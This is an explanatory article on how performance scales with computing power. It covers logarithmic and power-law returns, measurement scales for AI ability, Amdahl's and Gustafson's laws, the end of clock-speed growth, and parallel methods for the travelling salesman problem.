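# How much ability does more computing power buy, and when can parallel hardware replace faster hardware?

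## Units of computing, measures of ability and the shapes a return can take

Computers, brains and AI systems tend to do better at demanding tasks when they can use more computing. A chess program that examines more positions plays stronger moves. A language model, which is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, makes fewer errors after a larger training run. The size of the gain is much less obvious. Doubling the computing might double the ability, add a small fixed amount to it, or do almost nothing. It can also matter whether the extra computing comes from faster processors or from more of them. Two ordinary processors can perform as many operations per second as one that runs twice as fast, but on some tasks the second processor would sit idle most of the time.

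The usual unit is compute, the number of arithmetic operations a task uses, whatever hardware performs them. Serial speed is how fast one processor can carry out steps that must follow one another. Parallel hardware is any collection of processing units that work at the same time.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. By resources he mainly meant the data and compute that developers use for training, plus the compute a model uses while answering. A logarithm grows by the same amount each time its input doubles, so on his account going from one unit of resources to two adds as much intelligence as going from a million units to two million. Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential",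 and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Altman does not say what one point of intelligence is or how he would measure its value, and both claims depend heavily on the answers.

### Four shapes of return

Under a proportional return, P = aC, where P is performance and C is compute, so doubling compute doubles performance. Under a power-law return, P = aC^k, and each doubling of compute multiplies performance by the same factor, 2^k. An exponent of 1 is the proportional case, and an exponent of one half gives a factor of about 1.41 per doubling. A negative exponent describes a quantity that shrinks, such as the prediction error of language models as their training compute grows. Under a logarithmic return, P = a + b log C, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance. Under an exponential return, P = ag^C, and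 each additional unit of compute (not each doubling) multiplies performance by g.

Every case in the table starts at a score of 1 with one unit of compute, and the compute then doubles four times. The power law has an exponent of one half, the logarithmic return adds one point per doubling, and the exponential return doubles the score with every added unit of compute.

| Return | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
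|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Power law | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |

The shapes are easy to confuse over a short range. In the table, the logarithmic return is still ahead of the power law after four doublings, although the power law must eventually overtake it. A power law with an exponent of 0.1 is even harder to tell from a logarithm. After four doublings it reaches 1.32, while a logarithmic return with the same first step reaches 1.29, and noise would hide that gap in most experiments. After twenty doublings they reach 4.0 and 2.4. Identifying which curve a system follows therefore requires data over many doublings, which few experiments have.

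People mostly use the word "exponential" to describe progress over time. If a laboratory doubles its compute every year, its performance also doubles every year when the return is proportional, which is exponential growth, but grows only linearly when the return is logarithmic. So one cannot infer the return to compute from a capability's exponential growth without knowing how fast compute grew over the same years.

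Altman's two claims can be combined and checked. Let intelligence be the base-2 logarithm of resources, and suppose each added point of intelligence multiplies value by a factor m. Value then grows as a power law in resources, with exponent log2 m. If m is 2, value is proportional to spending. If m is 1.5, value grows as resources to the power 0.58, so doubling the budget raises value by only half. Exponentially growing investment therefore stays worthwhile only if m is at least 2, and value can grow exponentially with intelligence without meeting that condition. "Super-exponential" amounts to saying that m itself keeps rising and eventually reaches 2. That may be true, but Altman gives no figures for it.

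### Stretching the scale

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly half the time, and each doubling of compute doubles its odds, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. Four doublings raise the odds from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the success rate from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The odds grow in proportion to compute. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount with each doubling, which is a logarithmic return. The gains in success rate shrink at every step because the rate cannot pass 100%. If the model had started at odds of 1 to 16, the same four doublings would have raised its success rate from 6% to 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%, with each gain larger than the last. In percentage terms, returns would seem to accelerate early on and diminish later, even though every doubling of compute doubles the odds.

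One can also define a score as 2 raised to the power of the odds. The model that starts at even odds then scores 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, an exponential return to compute. Nobody would choose this scale in practice, but it ranks the five systems in the same order as the other scales do.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this as a general problem for tracking AI progress and uses chess as its example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, but exponentially on another scale that is about as natural. The paper argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, it would remain very unclear which numbers to give the ranks. It also discusses a view that defines intelligence as capability per unit of input, including training data and compute. On that definition,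 a system that improves only because its owners gave it more compute need not be more intelligent, and if its returns were logarithmic, its intelligence would eventually fall with every doubling of compute.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI the standard classes of scale from measurement theory, a branch of statistics and psychology. An ordinal scale fixes only the order, so it allows any transformation that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only a change of unit and a shift of the zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero and allows only a change of unit. On an ordinal scale, no statement about the shape of a return means anything beyond "more is better". On an interval scale, a logarithmic return is meaningful, because "each doubling adds the same amount" stays true under every allowed change. "Each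 doubling multiplies ability by 1.4" does not, because moving the zero alters every ratio, so power-law and proportional returns need a ratio scale. Altman's logarithm therefore requires at least an interval scale of intelligence, and whether one exists is open to dispute.

The best candidates for a measure of ability come from educational testing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains in its *Methodology* that item response theory was developed so that examiners could compare students who had taken different exams. The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In its common form, the logarithm of the odds of success rises linearly with ability minus difficulty. Epoch AI fits such a model to the results of many AI systems on many tests, and calls the resulting ability score the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *FAQ* on the index,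 a score is meaningless in isolation, but a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that correspondence still holds, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty only from which models succeeded and failed, and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people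 need for the task. Each equal step in difficulty therefore multiplies the human time by a constant, which would explain why points on the index correspond to doublings of the time horizon.

Sudden jumps in ability can also come from how ability is measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test reports only whether the score exceeds a pass mark, the published result stays at zero through many doublings of size and then jumps to one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe a 2023 experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues on the GPT family of language models. An apparently abrupt arithmetic ability disappeared when the experimenters replaced right-or-wrong marking with a measure of how far each answer was from the correct one. They could also produce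 similar jumps in image tasks through their choice of metric.

The choice of measure does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at successive stages of training on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only after the prediction error had dropped below a certain level. Rescaling the scores cannot account for this, since a flat stretch of a curve stays flat on any scale that preserves order, so some abilities probably do have a threshold.

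Other scales have a meaning that does not depend on a statistical model. Money, hours saved and problems solved all have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. But a count of problems solved depends on who drew up the list, and a list full of easy items will show quick gains followed by a plateau. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that models gained about 12 percentage points on a test of hard science questions for every tenfold increase in training compute. That is a logarithmic return of between 3 and 4 points per doubling, and it has to end once models answer every question correctly. Time is the cleanest measure, provided the task is fixed and has a definite answer. Because the theory of parallel computing is about time, it contains theorems, whereas the theory of intelligence consists mostly of arguments.

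### What exactly doubles

Doubling computing power can mean doubling the number of processors (scaling out) or the speed of each one (scaling up). Either change doubles the operations available per second. A thousand processors running for an hour use the same amount of compute as one processor running for a thousand hours. The question for parallel hardware is whether the two setups can produce the same result.

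The natural unit to count in a brain is the neuron. An animal with twice as many neurons has more units working in parallel and more room to store what it learns, but each neuron fires no faster. Artificial neural networks have parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Doubling them also adds storage, and it raises the compute needed for each answer. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a developer who doubles it may have built a larger model, trained a model of the same size on more text, or done some of each. Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer. A developer can double it by letting the model reason for longer, which adds steps in sequence, or by letting it try twice, which adds steps in parallel.

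Altman's "resources" combine several of these into one total. Money is a worse unit for comparing years, because he estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, so a dollar bought far more in 2024 than in 2023.

### Work, depth and Amdahl's law

Whether many processors can do the job of one fast processor depends on the structure of the computation. *CME 323* (Zadeh and Santucci, 2017), the notes of a Stanford course on distributed algorithms, presents the standard way to describe that structure. Each elementary step is a point, with an arrow to every step that needs its result. The work is the number of points. The depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows, which is the time the computation would take with unlimited processors, since each step in a chain has to wait for the one before.

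These two numbers pin down the running time on any number of processors quite tightly. Sort the steps into layers, so that no step depends on another in its own layer. A layer with m steps takes p processors m/p time units, rounded up, which is at most m/p + 1. Adding over all the layers gives the bound known as Brent's theorem:

work/p ≤ time on p processors ≤ work/p + depth

Extra processors can speed up adding 1,024 numbers, depending on how the additions are arranged. A program that keeps a running total has a depth of about 1,024, because each addition needs the previous total, and extra processors don't speed it up. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair sums in pairs, and so on, reduces the depth to 10. Sixteen processors then need at most 1,024/16 + 10 = 74 time units. With 1,024 processors the bound is 11, and even a million processors could not get below 10. Depth is a property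 of a method, and a task counts as serial only if every method for it is deep, which is much harder to establish than the depth of one method.

The bound ignores the time that real machines spend moving data between processors. It also implies that a user's bill is roughly proportional to work, since machines are rented by the processor-hour, while depth sets the shortest possible wait.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the best-known argument about the serial part in 1967, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, a share that had barely changed in ten years. This "housekeeping" looked sequential to him. He thought programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so it alone would limit any machine to between five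 and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

His paper has no formula. The usual one, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, states in order to dispute its use, is

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the running time, on one processor, that cannot be split, and N is the number of processors. If 95% of a task can be split, s is 0.05. Eight processors then give a speedup of about 5.9, which is respectable. Sixty-four give about 15.4, and 1,024 give 19.6. No number of processors gives more than 20, because the unsplit twentieth of the task takes as long as it ever did.

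One of Amdahl's reasons for preferring a single fast machine has since lost much of its force. The data of his time fitted Grosch's law, under which performance grew as the square of a computer's cost, a power law with an exponent of 2. Doubling the hardware in one system would therefore quadruple its performance. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switching between them, and gave 1.8 times the performance, because they interfered with each other.

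Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share in these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The team reported 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. The results differ because Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size, while Gustafson's users kept the running time fixed and made the problem larger, with a finer grid or more time steps. The serial part hardly grew with the problem. If the serial part takes a share s′ of the time on a parallel machine with N processors, the speedup over a single processor doing the same enlarged job is N + (1 − N)s′. For 64 processors and a share of 5%, that is about 61.

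Both formulas are correct. Engineers call the fixed problem strong scaling and the growing problem weak scaling. The first applies when the user wants the same answer sooner, and the second when the user wants a bigger answer in the same time. Gustafson's figure of 61 measures the work done, not the gain in ability. If performance on the task grows only with the logarithm of the work, 61 times the work is about six doublings, so ability rises by only about six small steps even though the 64 processors run at nearly perfect parallel efficiency.

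### Hard in work and hard in depth

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it needs grows no quicker than a fixed power of the input's size. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) illustrates the difference between fast and slow methods with an invented company that designs products from written specifications. Its program needs about n³ steps for a specification of n words, and a typical specification of 15,000 words takes a month. Competitors without the program must search about 2^(n/150) possible designs, which would take 10^16 years for the same specification at a million designs a second.

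If each firm doubles its processors and the work splits perfectly among them, the company gets a power-law return. In the same time as before, it can handle a specification 1.26 times as long, about 18,900 words instead of 15,000. The competitors can handle 150 more words than before, whatever length they had reached, and the next doubling adds another 150. Their return is logarithmic even though their search is ideal for parallel hardware, since no design has to wait for another.

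A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give fast methods for all problems with quickly checkable solutions. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The work that exact methods need for such problems outgrows the hardware as the problems get larger.

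P-complete problems are hard in another way. One processor can solve them fast, so the amount of work is manageable. What seems to be missing is a way to arrange the work with little depth. The benchmark for little depth is a method that, with a number of processors growing no faster than a fixed power of the input size, finishes in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Sorting passes. One processor can sort a million items in about 20 million steps, while a machine with a processor for every pair of items can make all the comparisons at once and then count, for each item, how many others it exceeds, in a few dozen steps. (This takes a million million processors and some 50,000 times the work. Better parallel methods exist.)

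The standard example of a P-complete problem is computing the output of an electronic circuit from its inputs, where each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Every problem that one processor can solve fast can be translated, by a highly parallel method, into a question about such a circuit. A highly parallel method for circuits would therefore make all of those problems highly parallel. Many researchers have tried and failed to find highly parallel methods for many of them, so most believe that no such method for circuits exists, though they have not proved it. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote that they knew of no problem that had been proved inherently sequential. Special cases can be much easier than the general problem. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is P-complete, but a version with two variables per constraint has a highly parallel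 solution.

P-completeness is also a statement about very large numbers of processors, and a P-complete problem can still be solved much faster with a fixed number of them. *The Parallel Complexity of TSP Heuristics* (Kindervater, Lenstra and Shmoys, 1989) showed that several quick approximate methods for the travelling salesman problem are P-complete, but that all of them get almost the best possible speedup on a fixed number of processors. Brent's theorem explains why. If a computation has a trillion steps of work and a depth of one million, a thousand processors finish it about 999 times as fast as one, and a million processors are still at least 500,000 times as fast. Depth becomes the main limit only beyond that point.

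## From faster clocks to more processors

For more than thirty years, people could speed up a task that was one long chain of steps by waiting for a faster chip. A processor's clock sets the pace of its basic steps, so a faster clock speeds up nearly every program, however many of its steps must run one after another. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles per second. By November 2004, the clock of Intel's new top desktop processor had reached 3.8 billion cycles per second, or 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) (Sandhu 2004, *Intel Pentium 4 570J*). Clock speed had risen about 5,100-fold, doubling about every two years and eight months.

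Then clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Intel had just cancelled a 4 GHz model, according to Tom's Hardware's *3.8 GHz P4-570 and E0 Stepping To End Intel's Performance Crisis*. Forecasters had expected about 30 GHz by 2010, but Intel's Core i7-4790K of 2014 had a top speed of 4.4 GHz, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. However, it had four processors (or "cores") on the chip instead of one, and about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million.

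Intel (2024) gave a maximum clock speed of 6.2 GHz for its Core i9-14900KS and called it the world's fastest desktop processor. An increase from 3.8 to 6.2 GHz in a little over 19 years is equivalent to one doubling every 27 years. According to AnandTech's *Intel Announces Core i9-14900KS*, the chip can draw 375 watts, and users who cannot keep it cool will probably get no more than 5.9 GHz. The FPS Review's *Intel Core 14th Gen i9-14900KS Launches* (2024) lists 24 cores, 8 of them fast and 16 slower but more energy-efficient.

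In data centres the number of processors has grown much further. AMD's EPYC 9996 server chip has 256 cores, a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a maximum of 4.1 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core EPYC 9996 Venice claims up to a 3.4x jump*. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gave the chip's launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026. AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, rely even more on parallel hardware. AMD launched its Instinct MI455X in July 2026 with 256 processors and a peak clock of 2.4 GHz, well below that of the 2004 Pentium. Each processor has four arithmetic units, each handling 32 numbers at once, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*, so the whole chip can handle 32,768 numbers at once.

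| Chip | Year | Highest clock | Processors on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 0.00074 GHz | 1 |
| Intel Pentium 4 570J | 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 1 |
| Intel Core i7-4790K | 2014 | 4.4 GHz | 4 |
| Intel Core i9-14900KS | 2024 | 6.2 GHz | 24 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 | 2026 (planned) | 4.1 GHz | 256 |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | 2026 | 2.4 GHz | 256, with 128 lanes each |

Serial speed depends on more than the clock rate. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) breaks down forty years of progress in microprocessors, a roughly millionfold improvement. The clock rate rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300. Processors also went from handling 8 bits at a time to 64, which Hennessy counted as a factor of 4, and from one core to 32. The remaining factor, between 10 and 20, came from executing more instructions per clock cycle. Early processors needed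 4 to 10 cycles for each instruction, while recent ones finish four or more instructions per cycle. They find instructions that do not depend on one another and run them at the same time, so even a single core has long contained some parallel hardware. Programs get this gain without being rewritten, but ordinary programs rarely have more than a handful of independent instructions at a time.

### Why the clocks stopped

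When a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a tiny store of electricity. The energy this takes is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge the store holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. If the transistor switches f times a second, its power is

power = C × V² × f

For decades, smaller transistors kept power use in check through a pattern called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. In each generation, manufacturers made transistors about 30% smaller in every direction. Capacitance fell to 0.7 of its old value, voltage could fall by the same factor, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast because smaller transistors switch faster. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.48, times as much power as before. It also took up half the area, so a chip of the same size held twice as many transistors and drew about the same total power. Real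 chips never followed the pattern exactly, and their power rose well before 2004, but they followed it closely enough to give users a much faster clock every few years.

The pattern depended on lowering the voltage, which could not continue. A transistor begins to conduct at its threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed therefore requires lowering the threshold too. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Horowitz (2014) gave this as the reason voltages stopped falling as they had before. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor near 1 volt. It also mentions leakage through the insulating layer inside the transistor, which becomes serious once that layer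 is less than seven atoms thick.

When the voltage can't be lowered, the same shrink leaves each transistor using 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98, of its old power. The chip still has twice as many transistors, so its total power nearly doubles every generation. After five generations, a 115-watt chip like the Pentium 4 would need more than 3,000 watts. Horowitz put the limit for a cheap air cooler, quiet enough for an office, at around 100 watts, which chips had already reached. Chip makers therefore lowered the clocks and used the new transistors for additional cores.

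If the clock speed stays constant and the voltage cannot fall, doubling the number of transistors to add cores still raises total power by 40%, even when each transistor's capacitance falls to 0.7 of its previous value. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, a 2011 paper, warned that power might soon limit the number of cores just as it had limited the speed of a single core. The EPYC chip has 256 cores, so the limit was looser than the warning might suggest, but the chip also draws 600 watts, about six times what Horowitz thought an office could tolerate.

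### One fast processor or many slow ones

One core is more useful to a user than two cores of half the speed. A processor that is p times as fast as each of p slow ones can carry out the first step of each slow processor's program, then the second step of each, and so on. Each round takes as long as one step on a slow processor, so the fast processor finishes no later than the slow ones would, and sooner if any of them were ever idle. The slow processors cannot always match the fast one. If every step of a task needs the result of the one before, only one slow processor can work at a time, and the job takes p times as long as on the fast one.

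Brent's theorem implies that p slow processors take at most 1 + p × depth/work times as long as one processor that is p times as fast. At equal compute, the single fast processor is never worse, but it is hardly any better when the work is thousands of times larger than p × depth.

The argument counts steps and assumes that memory keeps up with the processor. Real processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Sixteen processors can sometimes hold a whole problem in their combined caches when it would not fit in one, and then they can be more than sixteen times as fast as one of them. A single processor with sixteen times the clock rate and an ordinary cache could therefore be slower than the sixteen. But this advantage comes from the extra cache, which a designer could in principle give the fast processor too.

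The power formula explains why parallel hardware beats faster hardware on power and price. Within a processor's working range, a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If a designer reduces both by 20%, power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of the original. Two such cores together use about as much power as the original core and can do 1.6 times as many operations per second. By Amdahl's formula, they finish a job sooner than the single fast core if less than 60% of it is serial. They take about 69% as long as the fast core when 10% of the job is serial, and 125% as long when all of it is. This method works only while the voltage can still be lowered.

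This works for whole data centres too. NVIDIA, which makes most of the accelerators used in AI, wrote in July 2026 that operators of its Rubin chips could install up to 40% more of them within the same power budget by running each at a more energy-efficient setting. It said the effect on performance would be minimal. That is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, but the direction is what the formula predicts.

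The economics of single-processor speed have also changed since Amdahl relied on Grosch's law, under which performance grows as the square of cost. Chip designers now use a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, under which a single core's performance grows only as the square root of its transistor count. Doubling the transistors in one core makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while using the extra transistors for a second core offers up to twice the throughput. The economic argument now favors many small processors over the single large one that Amdahl defended.

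AMD prices the EPYC 9996 at $14,904 each when bought by the thousand, or about $58 per core. Each core uses about 2.3 watts, compared with 115 watts for the Pentium 4's single core. Nobody sells a desktop or server processor with a 12 GHz clock, so a user whose task is one long chain of steps that must run in order can spend more money without getting the answer sooner.

### Keeping the time and enlarging the task

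An engineer who simulates the airflow over a wing can use extra processors either to finish sooner, as Amdahl assumed, or to enlarge the job, as Gustafson's users did. Suppose the job takes 100 hours on one processor. Loading the wing's shape and saving the results take 1 hour, and the other 99 hours are arithmetic on a grid of points, which splits perfectly across processors. On 100 processors, the same simulation takes 1 + 0.99 hours, a speedup of 50. On 1,000 processors it takes 1.1 hours, a speedup of 91. By Amdahl's law, no number of processors can bring the time below the 1 hour spent loading and saving.

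If she instead enlarges the grid to fill the 100 hours, and loading and saving still take 1 hour, her 100 processors can do 9,900 processor-hours of grid arithmetic. A single processor would need 9,901 hours for the enlarged job, so the speedup is about 99, which matches Gustafson's formula.

The two laws appear to disagree because they measure the serial share against different running times, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains. In the enlarged job, the serial hour is 1% of the parallel run but 0.01% of the 9,901 hours that one processor would need. With a serial share of 0.01% and 100 processors, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 99. Newspaper articles missed this in 1988, after the Sandia team won a $1,000 prize for its result, and suggested that the team had disproved a basic law of computing, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA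 report.

With 99 times the computation, the engineer can make the grid in her wing simulation only about 3.2 times finer. Halving the distance between grid points in three dimensions multiplies their number by 8 and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. Resolution therefore follows a power law in compute with an exponent of one quarter, and each doubling of compute improves it by 19%.

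The larger job is also deeper. It has 3.2 times as many time steps to finish in the same 100 hours, and each step needs the result of the one before. Gustafson's users can manage this because the work grows by a factor of 100 while the depth grows by only 3.2. His argument doesn't help someone whose task grows only by adding steps, with no more work in each one.

### Why real programs split badly

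In *Thread Count Scaling Part 2. Blender and Clang* (easyperf, 2024), Bakhvalov measured how much faster everyday programs run on an ordinary Intel processor as they use more threads, which are streams of instructions that can run at the same time. The processor can run 16 threads, two on each of its four fast cores and one on each of its eight slower cores. He gave each program a fixed amount of work, as Amdahl's law assumes.

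Blender, which renders images, sped up the most. It divides a picture into small independent tiles, so the work should split almost perfectly. The speedup rose steeply up to 4 threads, more slowly up to 12 as the slower cores came into use, and more slowly again as pairs of threads began to share the fast cores, reaching 6.1 at 16 threads. Clang, which translates source code into machine code, had more than 2,500 separate files to process, but its speedup peaked at about 10 threads and fell to about 3.4 at 16. A search program written in Python did not get any faster.

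Fitting Amdahl's formula to Blender's 6.1 would give a serial share of 11%. That would be a wrong diagnosis. When many cores work at once, the chip gets hotter and lowers its clocks, and with all 16 threads running Clang the fast cores had fallen to 3.2 GHz. Bakhvalov therefore switched off the feature that lets cores run above their base speed. Blender's speedup rose to about 11 and Clang's to about 6.6. The formula would now give Blender a serial share of 3%, although the program had not changed. (The computer had not become faster either. All the cores now ran at lower clocks, and the speedup improved because the single thread used for comparison was slower.)

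Most of the remaining shortfall comes from counting 16 threads as 16 equal processors. The eight slower cores have a base clock of 1.5 GHz, against 2.1 GHz for the four fast ones, so together they equal about 5.7 fast cores. Running a second thread on a fast core adds about 30% in Blender, so doing this on all four adds 1.2. With the four fast cores themselves, the total is about 10.9, close to the measured 11. This estimate is rough because it ignores that the slower cores also do less in each cycle, but it leaves little of the shortfall to attribute to a serial part.

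Other programs in the test ran into different limits. Bakhvalov (2024), in *Thread Count Scaling Part 5. Summary*, traced the poor result of CloverLeaf, a physics simulation, to memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Zstd, which compresses files, and the Python search were limited by synchronisation, where threads must wait for each other. Standard Python is an extreme case because it normally lets only one thread execute at a time. Bakhvalov also cites figures from a 2023 conference talk for a set of standard tests in which every thread runs a separate program, so no thread waits for another's result. Ordinary programs still reached only 40% to 70% of perfect scaling, and scientific and media programs 20% to 65%.

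Memory is an even tighter limit on AI accelerators. The MI455X can do about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers 23.3 trillion bytes per second, or about 11.7 trillion such numbers. Each number fetched must therefore be used about 430 times to keep the chip busy. Multiplying large matrices, the main operation in training neural networks, allows that much reuse. A program that used each number once would leave more than 99% of the arithmetic units idle, and adding more units would not speed it up. According to NVIDIA, memory is also the main limit when a language model generates its answer.

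Processors that share a task must also exchange results, and the more finely the task is cut, the more data they exchange relative to the computing they do. In a simulation like the engineer's, each processor handles a block of the grid and needs the values along its neighbours' edges after every time step. A block of 100 × 100 × 100 points has a million points to compute and about 60,000 to exchange, or 6%. If she splits the same block among a thousand processors, each has 1,000 points to compute and 600 to exchange, or 60%. Enlarging the problem along with the machine keeps the blocks large, so Gustafson's programs lost much less time to these exchanges than a fixed problem would have.

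Finally, signals take time to travel. In one clock cycle of a 3.8 GHz processor, light travels about 8 centimetres. At the 30 GHz that forecasters once expected, it would travel 1 centimetre, about the width of a chip, and signals in a chip's wires are slower than light. A message sent through optical fibre from one end of a 100-metre data hall to the other takes at least half a microsecond, or 1,200 cycles of the MI455X. An accelerator that has to wait for a reply from the far end therefore loses at least 2,400 cycles each time, and a faster clock would increase that number.

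## The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, shows how fast the work in an NP-hard problem can grow. The obvious method is to measure every tour. From a fixed starting city there are n − 1 choices for the next stop, n − 2 for the one after it, and so on. This gives (n − 1)!/2 different tours, since each can run in either direction. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10^16 tours, which take almost two years to measure at a billion a second. A 21st city multiplies the work by 20, which raises the time to 39 years, and a 22nd raises it to about 800. A machine a million times as fast could handle only 24 cities in the original two years.

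Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better exact method in 1962. The best way to finish a trip depends only on where the salesman is and which cities remain, not on the order in which he visited the others. So for each group of cities and each possible last city in it, the program keeps only the shortest route that starts at the fixed city, covers the group and ends at that last city. To find this route, it tries each possible second-to-last city, looks up the best route for the smaller group and adds the final leg. There are about 2^n groups, with up to n last cities each and up to n second-to-last cities to try for each of those, so the work grows as n² × 2^n. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps per second.

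Adding one city multiplies this work by 2 × ((n + 1)/n)², which is 2.2 at 20 cities and 2.08 at 50. Doubling the processors therefore lets a machine handle slightly less than one more city in the same time. A millionfold increase, which is just under twenty doublings, raises the limit from 20 cities to 38. The number of cities a machine can handle grows roughly with the logarithm of its computing power.

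### Hard problems that split well

Exact search is one of the easiest kinds of work to divide among processors, even for NP-hard problems. In Held and Karp's method, different processors can handle all groups of cities of the same size at once, because the result for each group depends only on the results for groups one city smaller. With 60 cities there are about 60 rounds, and each consists of finding the smallest of at most 60 numbers, which takes six steps if the comparisons run in pairs. The whole computation would finish in a few hundred steps, but only with about 10^19 processors.

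With any realistic number of processors, the speedup is close to perfect, but large instances still take too long to solve. A thousand processors or a single chip that runs a thousand times as fast could handle about nine more cities in the same time, because either one divides the running time by only about a thousand. Kindervater and Lenstra point out in *Parallel Computing in Combinatorial Optimization* that hard problems stay as hard as before if the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a machine had n³ processors for n cities, and each processor did a billion steps a second, Held and Karp's method would take about seven months for 60 cities (216,000 processors) and about 480,000 years for 80 cities (512,000 processors).

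Practical programs that solve the problem exactly mostly use branch and bound. The program splits the possible tours into cases, such as those that use a certain road and those that do not. For each case it computes a lower bound, a length that no tour in that case can beat. If the bound exceeds the length of the best tour found so far, the program drops the case without examining its tours. Otherwise it splits the case again. Processors can work on different cases with little communication.

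Kindervater and Lenstra describe a 1986 test of this by Trienekens on five workstations of unequal power. The machines achieved 93% of a perfect speedup, after correction for their different speeds, on a 75-city problem whose search had 260 cases. Searches with only 30 to 60 cases still achieved more than 60%.

Adding processors can also change the order in which the program examines cases, which sometimes matters more than the number of processors. On a related NP-hard problem, scheduling 20 jobs on five machines, one processor examined 11,358 cases. When four processors shared the search, the busiest examined only 900, about a thirteenth as many. The reduction was more than fourfold because the program found good solutions earlier and could rule out more cases. The opposite can also happen, and Kindervater and Lenstra show a search in which two processors are slower than one. Using five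 to ten processors made the scheduling program almost no faster than using four, because the computer that handed out the work could not keep up with the requests.

### A quick method that resists splitting

One way to build a tour is to go to the nearest unvisited city and repeat until every city has been visited. This takes very little computation, but each choice depends on all the earlier ones, because they determine which cities are still unvisited.

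That dependence alone does not rule out a clever method that might predict the tour without following it. Kindervater and Lenstra proved that a highly parallel method of that kind probably does not exist. They translated any electronic circuit into a set of cities and distances, using gates that output "false" only when both inputs are "true", which are enough to build every other kind of gate. Each gate becomes a cluster of cities, and the distances lead the tour through the clusters in the order that signals flow through the circuit. Each wire between two gates becomes a pair of cities within reach of both clusters. The tour passes through a gate's outgoing wires before leaving its cluster if the gate's output is true, and skips them if it is false.

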